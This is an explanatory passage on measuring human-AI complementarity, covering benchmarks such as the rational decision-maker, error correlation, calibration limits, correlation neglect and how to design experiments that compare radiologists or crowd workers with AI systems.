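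Most real errors are partly due to chance. A radiologist may hesitate between two diagnoses and happen to pick the right one when the AI is wrong. Nobody could have known to prefer her answer on that scan, and it would be unfair to blame the team for following an AI that is usually right on such scans. The case-by-case benchmark is best understood as an upper limit on what a team could gain by choosing between two answers, because as a pass mark it would fail teams that made the best possible use of everything they knew.

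### A decision-maker with the same information

A fairer standard would allow for what the team could know at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, but not the truth. This imaginary person knows how often the human and the AI are right in cases of each kind, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. (More generally, they maximise the expected payoff, so some errors can count for more than others.)

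In the earlier example, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 50 of every 100 scans and disagree on the rest. Suppose that 20 of the disagreements concern patients whose records mention an old fracture. The radiologist is right on 15 of those and the AI on 5. In the other 30, the AI is right on 25 and the radiologist on 5. A rational decision-maker would side with the radiologist when the records mention an old fracture and with the AI otherwise. They would be right on 40 of the 50 disagreements, and so on 90% of all scans.

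| Benchmark | Correct | Gain of a team that scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Better member alone | 80% | +10 points |
| Rational decision-maker | 90% | 0 |
| All-knowing chooser | 100% | −10 points |

If the records contain no other useful clue, the team that scores 90% has done as well as anyone could by choosing between the two answers. It made ten more errors than the all-knowing chooser, but it had no way to avoid them.

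Guo and colleagues call the performance gap between the better member and the rational decision-maker the value of rational complementation. They use this gap as a scale, with the better member at 0 and the rational decision-maker at 1. Here the gap is 10 points, from 80% to 90% of scans right, so a team that gets 85% right has achieved half of the possible improvement.

They also divide a team's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. A radiologist who always sides with the AI scores 80%, and the whole 10-point shortfall is reliance loss. Another radiologist sides with the AI in 30 of the 50 disagreements, exactly as often as the rational decision-maker does, but picks those 30 at random. She gets only about 26 disagreements right, for a total of 76%, and her 14-point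 shortfall is all discrimination loss.

It is hard to estimate what a rational decision-maker would achieve. If many scans fall into a few recognisable kinds, a researcher can count how often each member is right in each kind, but if every case is unique, as with written texts, there are no repeated cases to count. A decision-maker who learned from such data would effectively have memorised the right answer to each case, and would perform nearly as well as the all-knowing chooser. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high estimate, which has this flaw, and a low one, for which they group similar cases and check the result on cases they did not use for the grouping. They base their main results on the high estimate and report that the low one supports the same conclusions.

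They applied this method to data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI. In every condition, the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the improvement available to the rational decision-maker, mostly because people followed the AI on the wrong questions. Since the high estimate is generous, the true shortfall may be somewhat smaller.

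In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the rational decision-maker barely did better than the AI alone. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that their answers added almost nothing. This finding is fairly secure because even the generous estimate left little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

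The rational benchmark is still demanding, because participants in an experiment rarely have the chance to learn how accurate they and the AI are on each kind of case. Falling short of it doesn't mean they were careless. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark is also an upper limit only for teams that choose between two answers. A team that averages two estimates of a house's price, or reaches a diagnosis that neither member had proposed, could beat it.

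### Average people and individual people

The order of averaging also matters when an experiment involves many people. The usual comparison is between the average team and both the average human alone and the AI alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), which examines how people manage stock with help from a language model, notes that complementarity for the average person does not imply complementarity for any individual.

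Suppose one radiologist scores 90% alone, another scores 60%, and the AI scores 80%. When given the AI's answers, the stronger radiologist ignores them and still scores 90%, while the weaker one copies them and scores 80%. The two radiologists now average 85%, which is better than both the AI's 80% and their solo average of 75%. The group passes the test for complementarity, even though neither radiologist beat the higher of their own solo score and the AI's score.

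The result is useful to a hospital that employs both radiologists, since their average accuracy rose. But the hospital could get the same 85% by letting the stronger radiologist work alone and giving the weaker one's scans to the AI. To find out whether anyone gained more than this, researchers have to compare each person's score with the AI's help to the higher of that person's solo score and the AI's. When they cannot measure the same person both with and without the AI, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* shows how to calculate the minimum share of people who benefited.

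### Which benchmark to use

The aggregate benchmark is the right one for deciding whether to deploy a team if the alternatives are the human alone and the AI alone. In the radiology example, the team that scores 90% is the most accurate of the three options. It scores 10 points below the all-knowing chooser, but that doesn't matter for this decision because no such chooser is available to a hospital.

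A hospital can sometimes have the radiologist and the AI work separately, sending every patient with an old fracture to the radiologist and letting the AI decide the rest. If this rule holds up on new patients, it gets 90% right, the same as the team. The team then has no advantage in accuracy, even though it beats both of its members. An evaluator should therefore check whether a simple rule for dividing up the cases would do as well as the team.

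The other two benchmarks help show how far a team falls short of its potential. The case-by-case benchmark gives the upper limit, since perfect choices would prevent another ten errors per hundred scans. The rational benchmark shows how many of those errors the team could avoid with the information it has. In this example, it could avoid none. Training the radiologist to choose more carefully would not help, so to improve the team's results, the hospital would have to give her or the AI new information, or find a way for them to reach better answers than either starts with.

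## Judging in advance whether a team can beat both members

Before a hospital tests an AI system with its radiologists, it can ask whether the team could beat both of its members. If the radiologist and the AI always give the same answer, choosing between their answers changes nothing, however accurate they are. The weaker member has to be right on some cases where the stronger one is wrong, and the person who decides has to recognise enough of those cases. Otherwise the team can beat both members only by reaching answers that neither gave.

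### Why people and AI systems make different errors

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why people and AI systems make different errors. One is information asymmetry, where one member of the team has information that the other lacks. A driver cannot see the readings from a car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an AI system cannot use a fact that nobody has digitised. The other is capability asymmetry, where the two process the same information differently. A radiologist interprets a scan using years of varied experience, while an AI system may detect variations too small for her to notice. In the experiments described earlier, the photographs of houses created an information asymmetry, and the image classifiers differed from people in capability.

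Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, look for differences in task definition, input, internal processing and output. Input and processing correspond roughly to Hemmer and colleagues' two sources. Outputs differ when, for example, the AI gives a probability for every possible diagnosis while the radiologist names only one. Task definitions differ when the two pursue different objectives. For example, a developer may have trained an AI to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days, while the doctor wants to know whether the patient will recover. Such a difference may simply make the AI worse at the doctor's task.

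A hospital can use these categories as a checklist before it collects any data. However, a difference between the human and the AI matters only if it changes their answers. A radiologist who talks to her patients has information the AI lacks, but if it never changes her diagnosis, it cannot correct any of the AI's errors.

### Each member has to be better somewhere

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives a simple model of when such differences can let a team beat both members. It divides the cases into types so that, within each type, the human's expected loss is constant, and so is the AI's. Nobody has to know what the types are. The main assumption is that the team's loss on each type lies between the human's and the AI's.

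Under this assumption, the team cannot achieve complementarity if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. If that member is the AI, the team's loss on each type is at least as large as the AI's, so its average loss is too. The team may still do better than the human alone.

A win becomes possible when each member is better on some type. Suppose there are two equally common types of case:

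| | First type | Second type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AI alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Team | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 |

The team is not the best of the three on either type, but it stays close to the better member on both, so its average loss of 0.175 is below the AI's 0.25. (It does worse than the human alone on the first type, and Donahue and colleagues prove that a winning team must always fail to improve on the human somewhere.)

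The model also shows how the person must use the AI. Let w be the weight on the human's loss, so that w = 1 means the team does exactly as well as the human on that type and w = 0 means it does exactly as well as the AI. Then:

L(team) = L(AI) + average of w × (human's loss − AI's loss)

In the example, w is 5/6 on the first type and 1/4 on the second. The last term is the average of −0.25 and +0.10, or −0.075, which lowers the team's loss from 0.25 to 0.175. For the team to beat the AI, the person needs more influence where they are better than the AI and less where they are worse. If w were the same on every type, the team's loss would be a weighted average of 0.30 and 0.25, which is never below 0.25.

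The members' average losses are therefore not enough to predict whether the team will beat both of them. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. The team's average loss could be 0.79, 0.53 or 0.45, depending on how the members' losses are spread over two types of patient and how the doctors use the algorithm, and only 0.45 beats both members. The team can beat both even when they find the same type harder. If the doctors' losses are 1.48 on one type and 0.02 on the other, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, a team with losses of 0.77 and 0.13 still averages 0.45.

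The rule about constant weights concerns losses, and it would be a mistake to apply it to predictions. A team that combines predictions with a constant weight can still beat both members, as a plain average did for the two patients with broken wrists.

Second, the conclusion depends on how finely a hospital divides its cases. Even if the AI is more accurate on wrists, ankles and hips, the radiologist may be right on some wrist scans that the AI gets wrong. If she can tell which ones, the team can beat both members on wrists, contrary to the model's main assumption. So when the AI is more accurate in every category in a hospital's records, complementarity is less likely but still possible.

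### Why well-calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team cannot guarantee a good result by using only its members' confidence to decide who is right on a particular case, even when that confidence is well calibrated. A radiologist is calibrated if, among all the scans to which she gives a 60% chance of a break, 60% show a break.

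The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions on which each member gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule determines the team's answer from these probabilities alone. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member in any setting. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain. Any other way of combining the probabilities will therefore be less accurate than the least accurate member in some setting.

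The following hundred scans show how this can happen:

| Radiologist's probability of a break | AI's probability of a break | Scans | Scans with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 |

Both members are calibrated. The radiologist gives a probability of 60% on 25 scans, 15 of which show a break, and 20% on the other 75, 15 of which do. If each member answers "broken" whenever their probability is above 50%, each gets 75 scans right. A team that averages the two probabilities gets 60 right. It misses all 30 breaks, because one member gives 60% and the other 20% on each, which averages to 40%. It also raises 10 false alarms where both members give 60%. A team that follows the more confident member gives the same answers.

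The pattern is contrived, but calibration does not rule it out. Each member's probabilities are accurate across all the scans that receive them, but may be badly wrong once the other member's answer is taken into account. For the same reason, it isn't always safe to follow a member who is 95% sure.

Peng and colleagues identify three kinds of extra information that can help:

- If a calibrated member is completely certain, the team can safely follow them. One member could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.
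- If the members' errors are independent, agreement between them is real confirmation.
- If the team has past cases with both members' answers and the truth, it can learn whom to follow. In the table, such a record would show that bones were broken exactly when the two disagreed, and a team that used this pattern would get all 100 scans right.

A team can be much more accurate than either member if their errors are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, so either member alone would make the fewest errors by answering "healthy" every time. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. Among a million patients, answering "healthy" every time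 gives 1,000 errors, while diagnosing the disease only after two flags gives about 610, more than a third fewer.

The theorem shows that complementarity can't be guaranteed, not that it is impossible or even rare. Campagner and colleagues describe it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules that depend only on the members' accuracies, but it concerns probabilities for individual cases. It also doesn't cover a radiologist who looks at the scan again after seeing the AI's answer, since she is using more information than the two probabilities. A vendor therefore can't promise a hospital complementarity just because its system gives well-calibrated probabilities.

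### How shared errors limit the gain

Suppose again that a radiologist is right on 70% of scans and an AI on 80%. Their error correlation measures how far they make mistakes on the same scans. It is zero if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. In the earlier example they were never both wrong, which is a correlation of about −0.33. The table shows what happens per hundred scans as the correlation rises:

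| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the radiologist right | Only the AI right | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0 | 20 | 30 | More than 60% |
| 0 | 6 | 14 | 24 | More than 63% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | More than 75% |

As the correlation rises from −0.33 to 0.5, the most the team can gain over the AI by choosing between the two answers falls from 20 scans to 5, and the radiologist has to be much better at settling disagreements for the team to gain anything. A large gap in accuracy has a similar effect. If the AI is right on 95 scans, including 27 that the radiologist gets wrong, and she is right on 2 that the AI gets wrong, she has to settle more than 93% of their disagreements correctly for the team to beat the AI.

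How well a team can settle disagreements depends partly on whether each member is more confident when right than when wrong. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied this with 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and several image classifiers sorted into 16 categories. A statistical model then combined the answers, so nobody had to decide how to use the AI's advice. On the most distorted images, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the answers. Adding people's confidence ratings (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifiers' confidence scores instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and a correction for each member's typical mistakes, it reached 74.8%.

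Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual way. They require a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, so their finding that this happens only when humans and machines are about equally accurate does not carry over directly to the aggregate benchmark. Their formula for the best possible combination is more useful here. Each member's evidence on a case is a signal with normally distributed noise. Let h and a be the strengths of the human's and the AI's signals relative to the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their evidence once the right answer is fixed. Then:

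(team's strength)² = (h² + a² − 2ρha) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the AI is the stronger member, subtracting a² gives the improvement:

(team's strength)² − a² = (h − ρa)² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The improvement is zero only when ρ equals h/a. For two equally good members, this would require a correlation of 1. If each is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, the best combination scores about 83% when their evidence is uncorrelated, 79% at a correlation of 0.4 and 76% at 0.8. Unequal members run out of useful differences sooner. With a human at 65% and an AI at 80%, the best combination scores 82% when there is no correlation, but barely above 80% at 0.4. (Above h/a, the formula allows a gain again, but only if the team counts the weaker member's evidence in reverse, which few people would think to do.)

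Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better member. (They are not the Guo and Wu who proposed the rational benchmark.) For two members of equal accuracy, they put the threshold at roughly that accuracy. In their example, two radiologists who are each 75% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.80, probably cannot gain anything by combining their answers.

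This claim does not hold up. The paper's formula for the threshold is exact only for members whose accuracy is near 50%. For two equally accurate members, it reduces to accuracy² ÷ (1 − accuracy), which is 2.25 at an accuracy of 75%. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula would not rule out a gain for these radiologists. The claim also conflicts with the result above that two equally good members with normally distributed evidence can gain at any correlation below 1. They can do so by following whoever is more confident, one of the rules the paper says must fail.

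The paper's data fit a gradual decline in gain as error correlation rises better than they fit a threshold. Among about 4,000 pairings of people and classifiers, those below the supposed threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points, and those above it gained 0.3 (confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). A hospital should therefore treat a high error correlation as a sign that any gain will be small and hard to detect, but should not reject a system just because the correlation is above a particular number.

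AI systems may also come to share more of people's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports that on real forecasting questions, language models' errors were often positively correlated with people's, and that changing the prompt only sometimes reduced the correlation. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues more generally that as AI systems learn from more of the information that people use, their predictions become both more accurate and more like people's. People would then add little on typical cases, though they might still help after a shock such as a pandemic, when past data are a poor guide.

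### Treating repeated evidence as new

The limits so far have come from what the two members know, but people can also combine good information badly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies people who do not realise that an AI is telling them something they already know. Zewe (2026) publicised this MIT study on 30 November 2026 in a news story, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

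Suppose a blood test favours a diagnosis by 3 to 1, and the doctor's other observations count against it by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 4, so she should reject the diagnosis. She then consults an AI that has seen only the same blood test and also favours the diagnosis by 3 to 1. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds again, gets 9 to 4, and accepts the diagnosis. She has counted the blood test twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

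In Kong and colleagues' model, the human and the AI each have a number of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A person with complete correlation neglect adds the AI's evidence to their own as if none of it were shared, after multiplying it by a number that represents their trust in the AI. Full trust is 1. The AI can make this person less accurate than they would be alone if

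overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

When a person trusts the AI fully, the AI does harm only if the overlap is above 50% and the AI is weak enough. The next table applies the model's formulas to a fully trusting person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, with an overlap of 90%.

| AI alone | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | Human alone |
| 65.1% | 75.1% | Human alone |
| 74.9% | 76.3% | Team |
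| 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

Between the first two rows, a better AI makes the team less accurate. The AI brings more evidence, but most of it is repeated, and counting it twice hurts the team more than the new clues help. Once the AI alone is more than about 65% accurate, further improvements help the team again, but the AI eventually becomes more accurate than the team. The effects in this example are small, about one percentage point or less.

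A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than either of them would alone, and would do better than both unless the AI already had all of the person's evidence. In this model, therefore, nearly every failure to achieve complementarity comes from how people use the AI.

Lower trust protects people from double counting when the AI is weak and repetitive, since at a trust of 0.5 the overlap has to exceed 75% before the AI can do harm. But it also leads them to make less use of a strong AI, which therefore overtakes the team sooner. The best level of trust depends on the AI and the task.

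An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, reached similar conclusions about numerical estimates. In its model, the benefit of assistance equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the human's and the AI's information overlap enough, the penalty is so large that the team is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

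To test their model, Kong and colleagues reanalysed data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
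| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |

The workers alone were right only 61.2% of the time, so both AIs helped a great deal. But neither team achieved complementarity. GPT-4o alone was significantly more accurate than the workers who used it, and the Llama team's small lead over Llama alone could easily be due to chance.

The main problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about 28% of the model's recommended weight. At that level of trust, even complete correlation neglect would do harm only if the overlap were above 86%, and the estimated overlaps were far lower. The data also ruled out complete neglect, but they were not enough to determine how much the workers allowed for the overlap. The harm described in the news story is therefore a prediction of the model that this experiment did not test.

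Kong and colleagues also simulated workers who trusted the AI appropriately. With GPT-4o, the simulated workers followed the AI on about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real ones, and the team's accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the simulated workers did 1.4 points worse than the real ones. The simulation used only the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question, while real workers could also spot mistakes in the AI's reasoning. A forecast based only on accuracy and confidence can therefore underestimate a team.

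### What a hospital can learn before it knows the right answers

Even without knowing the correct diagnoses for a set of scans, a hospital can list what the radiologist and the AI each have access to and count how often they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the better member is right in at least half of those cases. A team that chooses between their answers can therefore beat the better member by at most half the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 6% of scans, the gain is at most 3 percentage points, and the hospital may decide that a trial is not worth the cost.

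Frequent disagreement is harder to interpret. It may mean that the two have different strengths, or that one is bad at the task. Without correct diagnoses, the hospital cannot tell these apart, and it cannot calculate either member's accuracy, their calibration or their error correlation. Methods that combine human and AI judgments statistically have the same limitation. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which adapts Steyvers and colleagues' model to language models, estimates the correlation from cases with known answers.

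Borrowing these figures from another system is also risky. Under Kong and colleagues' theory, overlap should depend mainly on the subject if AI systems pick up clues at random from the same pool. In their data, overlap did vary by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning, but it was also nearly twice as high for Llama as for GPT-4o. In their model, the correlation between the two members' evidence equals the overlap multiplied by √(AI's capability ÷ human's capability), so it rises as the AI improves even if the overlap stays constant.

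Old scans with confirmed diagnoses are much more informative. Before anyone uses the system on a patient, the hospital can run the AI on these scans and compare its answers with the radiologists' original ones. This shows which member is better on which scans, how many of the AI's errors the radiologists could correct, and whether a simple rule could identify those errors. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes choosing between AI systems in a similar way, by measuring how much useful information each one adds to people's own judgments.

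Old scans cannot show how radiologists will respond to the AI's advice. Kong and colleagues could estimate their workers' trust only because they had each person's answers from before and after they saw the AI's response. A radiologist may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or notice something new when she looks at the scan again. To find out, the hospital has to let radiologists use the system and measure the results.

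## Designing a study that can detect complementarity

Even if a study scores the human, the AI and the team on the same cases, the choice of AI and cases can leave the team almost no chance of outperforming both the human and the AI. Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier experiments in which an AI explained its recommendations, and the AI alone did better than the team in all eight. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that moved people towards the AI's answers would have raised their scores, so the improvement was not evidence that explanations helped them notice its mistakes.

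### The 2021 experiment

Bansal and colleagues therefore paired people with an AI of similar accuracy. The participants were 1,626 crowd workers in the United States. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot studies, unaided workers scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. For each kind of review, the researchers picked 50 clear-cut examples on which their AI, a fine-tuned language model, was right 84% of the time. The AI answered 65% of the 20 LSAT questions correctly.

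About 100 workers did each task in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer, shown as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer
- reasons for the AI's two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" version, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI was unsure.

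For each kind of review, one group saw explanations that a researcher had chosen, and all the LSAT explanations came from people. Workers learned the correct answer after each case. For reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%, and they could not earn either bonus by copying the AI.

Every group that used the AI had a higher average score than both the unaided group and the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, workers scored 89% without an explanation and 88% with reasons for the AI's answer. On beer reviews and the LSAT, workers who saw such reasons accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews,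 workers who saw the reasons did better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, and the researchers suggest that workers learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the published data, combining all the groups that used the AI:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
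|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Team minus human alone, when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Team minus human alone, when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The AI was wrong in 23 cases across the three tasks, and in each of them workers with the AI did worse than workers without it. The teams still performed better overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong and workers overrode many of its mistakes.

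These figures also show why matching the AI's accuracy to the workers' mattered. They imply that on beer reviews the AI got right, workers scored about 81% alone and 92% with the AI. On those it got wrong, they scored about 86% alone and 73% with it. If workers kept these rates while the researchers changed the mix of reviews, the team would outscore both the AI and people alone only when the AI's accuracy was between about 54% and 90%. If the AI were right on 95% of reviews, for example, the team would score about 91%, which is below the AI. If it were right on only half, the team would score about 82%, just below the 83% for people alone. People would probably rely more on a better AI and less on a worse one, so the real limits would differ, but whether the same team outscores both can clearly depend on the cases.

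### Who or what counts as working alone

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the "human-only" condition already included advice from an algorithm. In the classroom experiment, 69 people played games based on real clothing sales and decided how much stock to order in each period. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

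| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both the formula's and the language model's recommendations | 0.534 |

The researchers treated the second row as the human alone, the third as the AI alone and the last as the team. They took the better of the two baselines in each game and averaged the results, which gave 0.484. The team's score of 0.534 was about 10% higher, a significant difference (p = 0.0001).

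The researchers chose a manager with a formula's recommendation as their baseline because companies commonly give managers such a recommendation and let them decide. For those companies, this is the right comparison, and a manager with both the formula and a language model did better than either the manager with the formula or the model with the formula. Because nobody in the experiment ordered stock unaided, it did not test whether the team beats an unaided person. That seems likely, but only if the formula's advice did not make people's decisions worse.

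The AI-alone score also needs a careful definition. The language model's orders varied from one run to the next, so the researchers ran it 100 times on each game and averaged the scores. With chat models, the choice of test can matter even more. Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, a question-answering experiment, and put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 88.4%, above the team's. Riedl and Weidmann, whose main analysis uses the same experiment, put it at 71%, below the team's.

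The two analyses used different subsets of the data, which may explain part of the disagreement. A language model's score also depends on the prompt and on whether it can reason at length before answering. A fair study compares the team with an AI set up as well as it would be if it had to work without a person, because a poorly prompted model makes complementarity too easy to achieve.

### The same people or different people

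Bansal and colleagues put each worker in only one condition, so practice in one condition could not affect performance in another. But differences between people then add noise to the comparison. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a researcher tests 100 people alone and another 100 with the AI. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points. If the same 100 people do both, and their two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 10 × √(2 × 0.5/100), or 1 point. Getting the same precision from separate groups would take 400 people, 200 in each group.

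People who take part in both conditions need different cases in each, or they will remember their earlier answers. The researcher should also randomise the order of the conditions. In the part of ChatBench that Riedl and Weidmann mainly used, everyone worked alone first, so the two researchers needed data from another group to check that practice and fatigue did not explain the improvement.

The choice also affects what a study can find out about individuals. A group can achieve complementarity on average even if no individual beats the higher of their own solo score and the AI's, as in the example of the two radiologists. In the inventory experiment, nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers calculated a minimum for the share of people who gained.

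If the higher of a person's solo score and the AI's score is 80 or less for 70% of people, and 60% of people score above 80 when they use the AI, then at least 30% of people must be in both groups, because the two shares add up to 130%. These people score higher with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. The researchers looked for the cut-off score that gave the largest guaranteed overlap.

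They estimated that at least 60% of people gained in the first game, 30% in the second and 36% in the third. The average individual gain was clearly above zero only in the first. These estimates are probably also somewhat high, because searching for the best cut-off picks up chance differences. Each game had about 21 people per arrangement, and two groups of that size with no real difference between them would produce an estimate of about 17% on average, if no scores were tied. The evidence that individuals gained is therefore strong for the first game and weaker for the other two.

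### Answering before or after the advice

Bansal and colleagues showed people the AI's answer straight away, which they acknowledge makes it almost impossible for people to reason independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates pathology experts made on their own with those they made after seeing an AI's. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they moved towards it whether or not this made them more accurate.

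If people answer before seeing the AI's advice, the researcher gets a human score and a team score from the same people on the same cases. But committing to an answer may affect how people treat the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues noted. People who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer, which would understate how well they do alone. Researchers can check for this with a separate group that never sees the AI. The method does not suit tasks like ordering stock, where each decision changes the conditions for the next.

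A hospital should test the sequence it plans to use. If radiologists will see the AI's answer alongside the scan, a result from radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's may not apply.

### Choosing the cases

Selecting cases to match the AI's accuracy to people's is a good way to find out whether a team can achieve complementarity at all, but it doesn't reliably predict how a hospital's own team will perform. To predict that, the hospital needs a random sample of its scans, or every scan from a certain period. It may want to add scans that the AI gets wrong, to measure how radiologists respond to them. It should then weight these scans in proportion to how often they occur in practice. Adding them may also make radiologists trust the AI less than they would at work, because they see it fail unusually often.

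Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews, because they could not score answers when the correct label was open to dispute. A hospital that leaves out scans on which experts disagree gets a more reliable ground truth, but learns nothing about how the team handles those scans.

The number of cases matters as well as the number of people. Riedl and Weidmann estimated whether the teams' advantage in the 2021 experiment would extend to other questions of the same kind. The advantage held for both kinds of review. For the LSAT it was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so the team might do no better than the AI on other LSAT questions. About 500 people did the LSAT task, but they all answered the same 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on only 7 of them. Recruiting more people would have made the score on those 20 questions more precise but barely improved the estimate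 for LSAT questions in general.

### Payment, practice and feedback

Participants in an experiment do not face the consequences that a doctor or judge would, so researchers often use money to motivate them to be accurate. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Only 47 described a bonus on top of base pay, and most gave no reason for the amount they paid.

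A bonus for accuracy may not encourage people to think. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual bonus pays the same for a correct answer whether people worked it out or copied the AI. If the AI is about as accurate as they are, copying it earns as much for less effort. Still, experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that higher stakes make people with AI advice more accurate, because they override the advice more often. A study that pays a flat fee may therefore underestimate how well a team would do when its decisions matter.

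Bansal and colleagues set their bonus thresholds above the AI's accuracy to discourage copying, but such thresholds can also reward people for ignoring the AI when copying it would be more accurate. Copying the AI on 50 reviews would give 42 correct answers and earn $2.10. Someone who expected to get 41 right alone, with a one-in-five chance of getting more than 45, would earn $2.15 on average. A bonus that rises steadily with the number of correct answers avoids this problem.

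Feedback changes how people use the AI. One worker in the 2021 experiment stopped following its advice on book reviews after getting two answers wrong. Another made several mistakes on beer reviews and then decided to follow the AI every time. A radiologist may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out, and so may take much longer to learn when to trust the AI.

Researchers can let participants who work with the AI practise with feedback until they know its strengths and weaknesses, and then score them while they receive only the feedback they would get at work. The people working alone need the same practice and feedback on the task itself. Otherwise, part of the team's advantage may come from better training.

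### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that when a team does worse than the AI alone, researchers can conclude that people relied on the AI badly only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Participants need to know which answers are possible and how the researcher will score them. They also need some way to work out how likely each answer is to be correct, given the AI's output.

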